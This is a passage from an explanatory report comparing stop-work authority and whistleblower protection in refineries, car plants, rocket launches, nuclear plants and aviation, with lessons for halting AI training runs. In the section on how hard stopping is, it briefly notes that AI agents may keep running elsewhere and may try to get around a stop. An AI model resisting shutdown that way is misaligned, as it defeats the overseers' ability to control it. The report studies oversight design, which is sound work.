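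Unlike the offshore and Energy Department rules, the refinery stop-work clause does not promise protection from reprisal. But refineries must assess their safety culture at least every five years, including whether their bonus schemes discourage people from reporting hazards.

The state is still working on the standard. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists a January 2026 public hearing on amendments but no effective date. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a separate bill, SB 966, which repeats the three steps and would require employers to adopt them by 1 April 2027.

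### How the Toyota cord works

The best-known stop in manufacturing is the andon cord on Toyota's assembly lines, named after a Japanese word for a lamp. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, gives the usual description, in which any worker can pull the cord and stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. The real system has an extra step that makes pulling the cord much less disruptive.

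When a worker notices a problem, such as a part that does not fit, they pull the cord (or press a button, in many newer plants). A light comes on above the workstation and a tune plays to call a team leader, but the line keeps moving. If the worker and the team leader solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point, usually at the end of the workstation, the leader cancels the call and the line does not stop. Otherwise the line stops when the car reaches that point.

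Suppose each car spends 60 seconds at a workstation and the worker pulls the cord after 20. The team leader then has 40 seconds to help before the line stops. If they need another 30 seconds, the line stops for only those 30 seconds. The stop usually affects one section of the line at first, because Toyota keeps a few cars between sections so that the next section can continue for a while. Once the problem is solved, the team leader or a more senior supervisor restarts the line.

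This is why Toyota can encourage workers to pull the cord over even small problems. A pull usually takes only a few seconds of the team leader's time, while a missed defect may end up in hundreds of cars. But the delay makes the cord unsuitable for someone whose sleeve has caught in a machine, so factories also need emergency stops that act at once.

Toyota's cord and the Californian recommendation both put a second person between the worker and the stop. The Toyota line stops if the team leader is busy or cannot decide, whereas the refinery unit keeps running if the operator does nothing. A laboratory could copy Toyota by letting any engineer start a ten-minute countdown to a halt, which a senior colleague could cancel after looking at the evidence. This would reduce false halts without letting anyone prevent a necessary halt by ignoring a warning, although it would only suit dangers that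 can wait ten minutes.

### Holding a launch and destroying a rocket

Rocket launches have one kind of stop before lift-off and a very different one afterwards.

Well before launch day, engineers write launch commit criteria, which are limits on conditions such as tank pressure, temperature, wind and lightning. For NASA's crewed launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, the team ordinarily waits 30 minutes after any lightning within 10 nautical miles of the pad or the flight path. Because the limits are agreed in advance, nobody has to decide how much lightning is too much while a crew sits on top of the rocket.

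Late in the countdown, the launch director polls the stations, each responsible for one part of the launch, such as the engines or the weather. Each answers "go" or "no-go", and a single no-go holds the countdown. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, nobody has to win the argument. A station can call a hold because a limit has been breached or because of something the criteria do not cover.

Only people with a station take part in the poll. Other engineers have to raise concerns with one of them or with a manager who will act. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had made their case to managers the night before. The station that called a hold normally has to report that it is ready before the launch director gives permission to resume the count. Senior managers can sometimes waive a written limit if engineers justify the exception.

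A launch becomes harder to stop as lift-off approaches. In the last half-minute of a shuttle countdown, onboard computers controlled the sequence because people would have been too slow. On 18 August 1994, the computers shut down Endeavour's main engines 1.9 seconds before lift-off, after a sensor showed a high temperature in one engine's pump. The shuttle did not fly until 30 September. Two seconds later, it would have been too late to stop the launch, because nobody could switch off the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters once they were burning.

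Stopping an uncrewed rocket that has gone off course after lift-off means ending its flight, usually by destroying it. At Cape Canaveral, the person with this power has traditionally been a range safety officer, who works for the military range and not for the company or agency launching the rocket. The officer follows the rocket's path on tracking displays. If the rocket crosses a line beyond which its debris could hit people, the officer sends a radio command that shuts off the engines or sets off explosives on board.

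The range safety officer can end a flight without the launch director's consent. The launch team has spent years on the mission and may hope the rocket will recover, whereas the officer's job is to protect people on the ground. The preset lines also simplify the decision, since the officer only has to judge whether the rocket has crossed one.

Many rockets now carry an automatic system that compares their position with the same kind of limits and acts without a human command. Falcon 9 first relied on one in February 2017. An automatic system is faster than an officer, but it still depends on the equipment that carries out its command. In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship veered off course on its first full test flight. The automatic system set off the rocket's explosives, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

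### When does the authority narrow?

Perez sorts stopping arrangements partly by how hard it is to stop safely. In his account, the rules grow more elaborate as stopping becomes more dangerous and takes more expertise. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, because the hazard is easy to see and stopping is generally safe, although a needless stop can still injure riders. Stopping a process plant requires an orderly sequence, and stopping one train affects others on the railway. Perez ranks AI agents as the hardest to stop safely, because stopping them in one place may leave them running elsewhere and they may try to get around the stop.

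The power to stop tends to be limited to fewer people where a mistaken stop would do more harm. The refinery standard reserves the shutdown for a qualified operator, and only a licensed operator may scram a reactor. Range safety, where a mistaken command destroys a rocket, also restricts who may give the command. Anyone on a Toyota production line may pull the cord, because a mistaken stop there does little harm.

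The offshore rule is an exception, because everyone on the rig may stop work on a well even though interrupting it can be dangerous. The regulator limited this authority by requiring an imminent danger, confining the stop to a particular task and making the person in charge responsible for stopping it safely. A laboratory that wanted every engineer to have halt authority but worried about badly executed halts could similarly let anyone call a halt and have trained staff carry it out.

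Whirlpool is an exception in the other direction. Stopping maintenance on a wire screen endangers nobody, but federal law gives workers no power to do it, probably because Congress was reluctant to take control of the workplace away from employers. Toyota gave its workers the cord by choice, because the company gains when they catch defects early. The US government did not require offshore companies to go further than a right to refuse until after a disaster.

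The cost of stopping seems to matter less than its danger in deciding who may order a stop. A held launch can waste a day's work by hundreds of people, and a stopped assembly line loses production by the minute, yet NASA and Toyota both let people below the top managers stop them. They limit the cost with written criteria and a short delay instead of taking the authority away. If halting a training run is safe but expensive, these examples favour giving many people the authority to do it. However, the sample is small and mostly American, and the texts seldom give reasons for their rules.

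The table compares the arrangements on the five questions.

| Arrangement | Who may stop? | On what sign? | What stops? | Who may restart? | What protects the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse (*Whirlpool*) | Nobody; a worker may only decline | Real danger of death or serious injury, with no time for other remedies | The worker's own task | No restart needed; other work continues | A ban on discrimination, but no right to pay for time not worked |
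| Offshore (30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931) | All personnel, including contractors | Imminent danger to people or the environment | The dangerous task or activity | The one person with ultimate work authority | Authority "without fear of reprisal" |
| Energy Department sites (10 CFR 851.20) | Any worker | Employees face imminent danger or another serious hazard | Work, under the site's procedures | Left to the site's programme | A right "without reprisal", if the stop is justifiable and responsible |
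| California refineries (8 CCR 5189.1) | The qualified operator in charge; any employee may recommend it | A process safety hazard | Part or all of an operation or process | The employer, after a review that includes an operating employee | No promise in the stop-work clause |
| Toyota andon cord | Any worker on the line, if nobody clears the problem in time | Any problem with the work | Usually one section of the line at first | The team leader or a supervisor | Company custom |
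| Launch hold | Any station in the poll | A breached criterion or the station's own judgement | The countdown | The launch director, once the station is ready | Calling a hold is part of the job |
| Range safety | The range safety officer or an automatic system | The rocket crosses a preset limit | The flight, permanently | Nobody | The officer does not work for the launch team |

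## What protects a person who stops work from retaliation?

American law gives much more protection to people who report a danger than to people who stop the work that causes it. If a nuclear plant fires an operator for telling the NRC about a faulty pump, the operator can win the job back under a federal statute for nuclear workers. An operator fired for shutting down the reactor has a weaker case, because the statute does not list shutdowns among the acts it protects.

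A stop is also more likely than a report to anger an employer, because it takes the decision away from the manager and costs money at once. But a report can fail because it leaves the decision with the manager. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) contrasts two American plants with bad records. At Millstone in Connecticut, workers kept quiet about problems because they feared retaliation. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, workers spoke up, but managers kept putting off cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart. In 2002, workers found that leaking water had corroded nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's metal lid, leaving about a quarter of an inch. Protection for reporting would have helped at Millstone, but Davis-Besse needed someone with the power to make the managers stop.

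### Which acts does the law protect?

The main law protecting nuclear workers from retaliation is section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* reproduces in full. It bars employers from punishing employees who report a suspected breach of nuclear law, testify about one, help with an official proceeding or refuse to take part in an unlawful practice. A refusal is protected only if the employee has first told the employer what they think is illegal. The law covers plant owners and their contractors, the NRC, the Energy Department and many of the department's contractors.

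An operator who scrams a reactor has not necessarily done any of these things. The list ends with a general clause about other action "to carry out the purposes of this Act", but the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021) explains that courts require a protected act to concern safety "definitively and specifically". (The board is a panel of judges that hears disputes over NRC enforcement.) A scram for safety reasons should pass this test, but the operator would have to show that it does, which a colleague who only reported the problem would not have to do. Operators can improve their position by promptly telling a supervisor which rule or limit was at stake, because the law protects that report in its own right.

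Section 211 also does not protect employees who deliberately break nuclear law without their employer's direction. If an AI laboratory copied this exception for its own safety and security rules, an engineer who bypassed an access control to halt a run could lose all protection. The laboratory would therefore need to give engineers a permitted way to halt runs.

Most other private-sector workers rely on section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects complaints about workplace safety and the narrow right of refusal that the Supreme Court upheld in the Whirlpool case. Some transport laws go further. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, truck drivers may refuse to drive if they reasonably fear serious injury to the public, even if they don't fear for themselves. They must first have asked the employer to fix the problem, without success.

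Railway workers have the protection closest to a right to halt. They may refuse to authorise the use of track or equipment that presents an imminent danger, as long as they act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. Formally, the worker only withholds a signature, but trains that need it cannot run. A laboratory could get a similar effect by requiring a safety engineer to approve each further day of a training run. An engineer who declined would halt the run by refusing a task of their own, which lawmakers have been more willing to protect. This would not help with a danger that appeared after the engineer had signed for the day.

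The offshore rule and the Energy Department's rule for its contractors both forbid reprisals for stopping work, but the offshore rule has no complaint procedure of its own. The department's procedure for retaliation complaints, in Part 708 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is for workers who disclose a danger, take part in congressional proceedings or refuse dangerous activities. Its statement of scope does not mention stopping other people's work, so a contractor's employee punished for doing that would probably have to present the stop as a disclosure or a refusal.

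### How does a claim work?

A worker who complains of retaliation has to show more than unfair treatment. The table sets out the steps under the two main laws.

| Step | Section 211 (nuclear) | Section 11(c) (general workplace safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected act | Reporting a violation, testifying, assisting a proceeding or refusing an unlawful practice | Complaining about workplace safety, testifying or refusing a task under the Whirlpool conditions |
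| Employer's knowledge | The employer knew of the act or suspected it | The same |
| Adverse action | A change to pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment | Dismissal or other discrimination |
| Causal link | The act was a contributing factor | The employer would not have acted without it |
| Burden of proof | The worker proves the link; the employer must then give clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway | The Labor Department proves the whole case on the balance of probabilities |
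| Time limit for a complaint | 180 days | 30 days |
| Access to court | The worker may sue if the Labor Department takes more than a year | Only the Labor Department may sue |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation and legal costs | Reinstatement, back pay and other relief that a court finds appropriate |

Suppose a plant dismisses two people on 1 April, a month after each complained about safety. The one with a claim under section 211 has until 28 September to file it, while the one with a claim only under section 11(c) must file by 1 May, perhaps before finding a lawyer.

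The rules on cause matter even more, because employers can usually find a second reason for a dismissal, such as a budget cut. Under section 211, the worker has to show only that the report contributed to the decision. The plant must then produce strong evidence that it would have cut the job anyway. Under section 11(c), the government has to show that the worker would have kept the job if they had said nothing. Section 211's time limit was also 30 days until 1992, when Congress extended it and made clear that the law covered reports to the employer.

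The process can be slow despite short official deadlines. The Labor Department is supposed to investigate a section 211 complaint within 30 days and issue an order within 90. Congress gave workers the right to go to court after a year, which suggests it expected many cases to take longer than 90 days.

The NRC has a parallel rule, 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (2011). The NRC can fine a company that retaliates, or suspend or revoke its licence, but workers have to go to the Labor Department to get their jobs back or recover lost pay. The rule also bans employment contracts and settlements that discourage workers from reporting safety problems. Companies may still discipline someone who has reported a problem if they have a legitimate reason.

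The Nuclear Regulatory Commission penalises retaliation partly because it can discourage workers from raising safety concerns. Its *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* says workers must feel free to raise concerns whether or not they turn out to have merit. The same principle would protect an engineer who halted an AI training run over a concern that proved unfounded.

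### What happened at Watts Bar

The Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee is an example of how managers can weaken operators' authority without formally removing it. On 11 November 2015, operators were starting up Unit 1 after a maintenance outage. They had only a backup drain line to control the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water at the right pressure. The level rose out of control until they started using another system. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *2020 Reactor Actions*, the operators also departed from approved procedures and did not record the event accurately in the control room log.

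Several licensed operators told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that managers were basing decisions on the schedule instead of safety, Lochbaum reports. The NRC learned of the startup problem later in November and immediately began an inspection, according to its *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant*. The plant belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. In January 2016, TVA's inspector general received a complaint about a chilled and hostile environment among the operators. The inspector general investigated and shared its findings with the NRC, according to its *Request for Final Action* (2017).

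On 23 March 2016, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) a letter titled *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*. The NRC concluded that operators at a TVA nuclear plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation and thought nobody was dealing with their concerns. It also had information that people outside the control room had improperly influenced and directed licensed operators, and that this had affected how the plant ran. The NRC had not found any serious safety violations at that point. It gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan, and TVA replied in April that it had changed several senior managers and some of its processes.

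The problem extended beyond the control room to the plant's maintenance department, where only 36 percent of workers surveyed in 2016 felt free to report problems, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*. After mediation in June 2017, TVA agreed to a long list of corrective actions, which the NRC made binding in an order. The NRC was still holding public meetings on TVA's progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

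Lochbaum is generally critical of the NRC but thinks its interventions on safety culture at nuclear plants have worked and lasted. Watts Bar is a reason for some doubt. When the NRC sent its letter in 2016, TVA was already under an order about its treatment of safety concerns, which covered all three of its nuclear plants. Despite the order, the operators' fear had returned, or perhaps had continued throughout.

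On 6 November 2020, almost five years after the startup, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed penalties totalling $903,471 and cited two managers and a plant operator (*NRC Fines TVA More Than $900,000 for Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*, 2020). The agency found that control room staff "did not stop when unsure" and had let production override safety. It also found that two employees had improperly changed the startup procedure, which allowed the startup to continue before the reactor reached a required temperature.

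In July 2021, after TVA contested the findings, the NRC dropped its claim that some of the violations were wilful, and the penalty fell by two-thirds to $303,471 (*Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty $303,471*, 2021). The NRC had originally proposed that same amount because a TVA employee gave investigators incomplete and inaccurate information, so it seems TVA was not fined for continuing the startup or for the pressure on its operators.

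The operators at Watts Bar had authority over the reactor under their licences and procedures. But few people may be willing to use such authority if managers can reward staff for keeping to the schedule and make life unpleasant for those who delay it. The regulator may then find no dismissal or demotion to punish.

### The fine that the NRC withdrew

In a separate case, the NRC accused TVA in August 2020 of retaliating against two employees who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. One worked at TVA's Sequoyah plant and the other at its corporate office. In March 2018, a director had filed a complaint accusing several colleagues, including these two, of undermining her. TVA's lawyers investigated, and the company put both employees on paid leave. The Sequoyah employee resigned to take another job, and TVA dismissed the corporate employee in January 2019.

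The NRC fined TVA $606,942. It also imposed an immediate five-year ban from nuclear work on the vice-president who had decided on the dismissal. He had followed the advice of TVA's lawyers and consulted an internal review board that checked proposed discipline for retaliation. A licensing board found no evidence that the lawyers and reviewers had acted as cover for him. According to the passage quoted in Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert*, the NRC's staff had described many disputes about safety concerns but had not shown that these concerns led to the dismissal. The staff withdrew the ban in January 2021.

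The case against TVA itself failed mainly over what counts as an adverse action. On 3 November 2021, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled that the dismissal counted, but the director's complaint, the investigation and the paid leave did not. Section 211 prohibits changes to the terms of someone's employment, and the board contrasted it with the False Claims Act, which also protects workers from threats and harassment. The board was ready to hear evidence about why the dismissal happened. Five days later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew the whole case, including the fine (*Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty*, 2021), so the board never decided whether the dismissal was retaliation.

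Under the board's reading, an engineer who halted a training run would have no claim under wording like section 211's if the AI company responded by investigating them for months and sending them home on full pay. Colleagues would probably still be discouraged from doing the same. A law meant to protect people who halt runs would therefore have to cover threats, investigations and suspensions, while still allowing an honest inquiry into what happened. One way to do both would be to have someone outside the company conduct the inquiry.

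The NRC sometimes gets an employer to make changes even when the employee's punishment was small. In 2020, the Armed Forces Radiobiological Research Institute in Maryland settled a case over an employee's two-day suspension. The institute agreed to improve its safety culture programme and bring in outside help, and in return the NRC did not formally cite or fine it.

### What happened to workers at Hanford

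Contractors are now cleaning up radioactive waste at the Hanford site in Washington state, where the US government made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Two retaliation disputes there show how long a worker may wait for a resolution, even when the outcome is good.

In 1997, pipefitters working for the contractor Fluor refused to install a valve because its pressure rating was lower than the planned test pressure. Fluor laid off members of the crew and, later, colleagues who had supported them. In 2005 a jury awarded eleven pipefitters about $4.8 million, and Washington's supreme court upheld the verdict in 2008. The pipefitters won under a state doctrine that forbids employers to dismiss people for reasons that violate public policy. Courts develop this doctrine case by case, so it can cover acts that no statute lists.

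Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at the contractor URS, worked on a plant to treat Hanford's waste. In 2010 he submitted a list of unresolved technical problems, including doubts about whether the plant could mix the waste safely. He was removed from the project days later. URS kept him on in a basement office with little to do, then laid him off in 2013. In 2014 a federal appeals court confirmed that he could take his section 211 claim to a jury. The company that had bought URS settled in 2015, five years after his removal, for $4.1 million without admitting fault.

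Both cases ended in large payments, which may make them unusual. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found that the Energy Department had issued only two violation notices in twenty years for contractors' retaliation against whistleblowers. The auditors concluded that the department had done too little to hold contractors accountable, although two notices alone could also mean that retaliation was rare. In 2013 the department had decided that it lacked the power to enforce part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, a power it had used before. Contractors could often charge the government for the cost of fighting retaliation claims, while a worker had to find a lawyer willing to wait years for payment.

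### Can staff object without stopping anything?

An NRC employee who disagrees with an official technical position can submit a differing professional opinion. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a panel of three people reviews it, and ideally they have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can remain anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and can appeal if the panel's answer seems inadequate. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this to a channel that only passes objections upwards, because the panel has to try to resolve the disagreement. She suggests that an AI project could use its internal auditors as the panel and open the process to contractors.

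The process is a poor substitute for a halt, because the agency's position generally stands while the panel considers the objection. It could work well for a disagreement about whether next month's training run is safe to start, but an engineer cannot wait for a three-person panel's review if a model is attacking another company's computers now.

Lochbaum cites surveys of NRC staff in which 22 percent thought in 2005 that using the process would damage their careers, compared with 16 percent in 2009 and 18 percent in 2012. In both 2009 and 2012, only 15 percent said they would be willing to raise a concern this way, so fear of career damage explains only part of the reluctance. Some staff may prefer to talk to their manager, or may expect the panel to change nothing.

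NRC employees reported more fear in response to other questions. In 2012, 39 percent of the agency's workforce did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal. The share who felt unable to report a suspected violation of the law without such fear rose from 8 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2015. Lochbaum notes that the NRC had intervened at the San Onofre plant in California when nearly 25 percent of the workers it interviewed expected managers to retaliate against people who took concerns to the agency. The comparison is loose because the survey questions differed, and his figures are more than ten years old. But they suggest that writing a good procedure is not enough, even at an agency that checks whether other organizations have made it safe to speak.

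Legal protection for using such channels is also uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' retaliation complaints, has called the question "untested". She adds that the law for federal contractors protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree so much about the risks. One proposal she discusses would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

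### What protects AI workers?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and few laws yet covered the risks that worried them. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed, but they did not ask for a right to halt work.

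A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it would drop terms in its exit agreements that threatened the vested shares of former employees who criticised the company. The NRC's rule would have barred a nuclear plant from using such terms to discourage safety reports. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and in its safety policy of the same month Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. Both companies promised not to retaliate against people who reported concerns. Neither commitment clearly covers an engineer who halts a run, and a company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

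California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies developing the largest models. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The burden of proof works much as it does under section 211. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

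SB 53 protects disclosing information, not halting a run. If an engineer on the safety team halted a run and immediately explained the danger to a manager, the law could cover the explanation, but the company could say it dismissed the engineer for interrupting the run. An engineer who only keeps the computers running may not be protected even for reporting a danger. California's courts, like Washington's, allow some claims over dismissals that violate public policy, and another California law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts. Someone who halted a run to prevent a serious crime might succeed with one of these arguments, but would be taking a considerable risk.

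The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, go to court if the department took too long, and win reinstatement and double back pay. Because the bill as introduced protects people who provide information or assist an investigation, it would not clearly protect someone who halted a run. Its test of danger also has the weakness that Hastings-Woodhouse found in the law for contractors.

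Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors and former staff, and it protects people who turn out to be wrong if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. If an employer then harms them, the employer has to prove that it had another good reason. But the directive leaves people liable under ordinary law for acts that were not necessary to reveal a breach, and halting a training run is rarely necessary to reveal one. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some dangers during training may not be breaches.

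The EU's 1989 directive on health and safety at work comes closer to protecting someone who halts work. Under Article 8, workers must be able to take appropriate steps when they or other people face serious and imminent danger and they cannot reach their immediate superior. Their employer may not disadvantage them for it unless they acted carelessly or negligently. British law offers similar protection without requiring that the superior be unreachable, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in 1999 that the "other persons" it covers can include the public.

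Lawmakers wrote these provisions with fires and machinery in mind, and a court might not accept that a training run poses an imminent danger. Still, they protect people who stop work, including for the safety of others, and they excuse an honest mistake made with reasonable care. A joint AI lab could put similar terms into its employment contracts, and it might have to, because national labour law may not cover the staff of international organisations.

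## Do people use the authority to stop when they have it?

Airline pilots have an unusually clear duty to stop, and they rarely act on it. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise out of position as it nears the runway, airline policy usually requires the crew to break off the landing, climb away and try again. This is called a go-around, and pilots don't need permission to do it. Crews go around in only about 3 percent of the cases where the policy requires it, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation.

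An approach is unstable if the aircraft's speed, path, rate of descent, engine power or landing configuration is outside set limits below a certain height, commonly 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. Up to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon the landing and go around in about 3 percent of those. Blajev and Curtis took these rates from earlier analyses. Airlines that track compliance with their go-around policies told them off the record that it was 3 to 5 percent, but a couple reported close to 100 percent, so low compliance is not inevitable.

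Continuing is sometimes a serious mistake. About 65 percent of airline accidents happen during approach and landing, and Blajev and Curtis estimate that go-arounds could prevent roughly half of all accidents. That estimate may be too high. They assume that a go-around would have prevented more than 80 percent of approach and landing accidents, but elsewhere they give a similar figure, 83 percent, for runway excursions alone, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. Excursions make up about a third of accidents, so on that basis go-arounds would prevent about 27 percent of accidents, which would still be a large benefit from an existing rule.

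### Why do pilots continue?

The Presage Group, a consultancy to which Curtis belongs, surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world about their most recent unstable approaches. Some pilots had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. For these pilots, the researchers chose at random which of the two events to ask about. They could then compare the events without worrying that cautious pilots had supplied all the go-arounds and bold ones all the landings. (The two groups ended up quite unequal, at 16 and 36 percent of the sample. Either the draw favoured one group or more pilots dropped out of the other, and dropouts would weaken the comparison.)

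The table shows how these two groups answered. Scores are out of 6.

| Measure | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling a landing | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the situation as risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
| Felt confident about flying a go-around | 5.29 | 5.34 | No |
| Were generally willing to challenge the crew | 4.92 | 4.96 | No |
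| Agreed with company policy on go-arounds | 4.29 | 4.24 | No |
| Said their company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% | No |

Pilots who landed from an unstable approach mostly did so because they did not think they were in much danger. Fear of their employer does not seem to explain the landings. Hardly any pilots worked for an airline that punished go-arounds, and nearly half of those who landed said their company reprimanded pilots for doing so.

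Their memories may exaggerate this difference, since a pilot who landed safely has reason to remember the approach as manageable. The situations also differed somewhat, with pilots who went around more likely to have met wind shear (20 percent versus 13) or poor visibility (19 percent versus 10). Even so, the pilots who landed tended to agree afterwards that they should not have done so, scoring 4.15 out of 6 on that question, compared with 1.43 for those who went around.

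Colleagues in the cockpit mattered too. Among pilots who went around, 56 percent recalled someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. Fewer than half of the crews that landed had discussed a go-around. Pilots who landed also reported slightly more pressure from their peers, but no more pressure from their company.

Many pilots think the rule is too strict. In a second experiment, the researchers asked them when they would go around by their own standards. The pilots wanted the aircraft on the right path by about 800 feet, but thought they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. A pilot who has often corrected a fast approach and landed safely has learned that the limit at 1,000 feet can be ignored. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the rules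 because nothing bad has followed.

Pilots have some reason to avoid going around. Flight crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, and the risk of losing control is higher in a go-around than in other phases of flight. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when landing would be more dangerous, and they propose revising the criteria. But the approaches that pilots continue include the most dangerous ones, and a crew that has misjudged its situation will have trouble recognizing them.

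### Workers who stop every week

Some workers stop work so often that they hardly notice it. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), one researcher spent three months inside a water utility and went out with six of its repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. At least one crew stopped a job on more than half of the days observed. New operators swapped advice about which jobs to hand back and saw this as part of learning the trade.

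The crews rarely described these decisions as being about safety. They stopped because another crew had better tools, the job needed more people, or it would outlast the shift. Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew considered leaving unfinished, so their figures include much ordinary rescheduling and are not comparable with the go-around rate. Many of the stops still made the work safer, for instance by keeping a tired operator from starting a long repair.

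Stopping was easy because the work could continue in another way. A crew called the dispatchers, told them what the job needed and drove to the next one, without having to persuade anyone. Crews were more reluctant to stop when a household had no water, when they had already dug a hole in the street, or when no replacement crew was free. Operators at the most remote depot, who often heard what became of the jobs they had dropped, were more conscious of the burden on colleagues.

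In focus groups with other workers, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that workers' own willingness to stop only partly explained whether they did. People held back because they feared how others would react, disagreed about the danger or doubted that anyone would find them credible. Job security and experience also mattered. Support from managers and the team made stopping easier, as did a written stop-work policy that workers could cite as their reason.

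The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) cites a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a consultancy. The 2,600 workers surveyed, most of them in oil and gas services, said they intervened in only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. They expected the other person to become angry or defensive, and doubted that they could stop the act. The 39 percent is much higher than the pilots' 3 percent, but people may overstate how often they speak up, whereas airlines can check their pilots against flight data.

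The highest counts come from car plants. In *Toyota Kata* (2009), the management researcher Mike Rother writes that workers at one Toyota plant normally pulled the andon cord about 1,000 times per shift. When the number fell to 700, the plant's president called a meeting of all employees. He told them that either they were having problems and not asking for help, or they were having fewer problems. In the second case, the plant had more team leaders than it needed and should run with smaller buffers of parts. This is one anecdote about one plant, and most pulls do not stop the line.

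### Challenger: the engineers could only advise

The people who best understood the danger of launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no power to stop the countdown.

The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were built in sections, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA that cold weather could stiffen the rings and keep them from sealing in time. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight. The forecast for the morning was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

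Thiokol's team left the conference call to talk privately. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven crew members.

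Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch by sticking to their engineers' advice, because NASA wanted the company's written approval. The launch director could also have held the countdown, but nobody told him or NASA's most senior officials about the argument. The engineers were not part of the launch poll, so they had to persuade someone who was reluctant to stop.

The engineers who argued against launching Challenger had stronger evidence than they showed. Their charts covered only flights with damaged O-rings, and some of those flights had launched in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they normally had to prove a launch was safe, but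 the night before this one they felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. NASA and Thiokol had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, analysed them and judged the risk acceptable each time, until damage seemed normal. If she is right, giving the engineers a veto would have helped only on the evening before the launch, because they had themselves accepted the damage on earlier flights.

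### Deepwater Horizon: the crew explained the warning away

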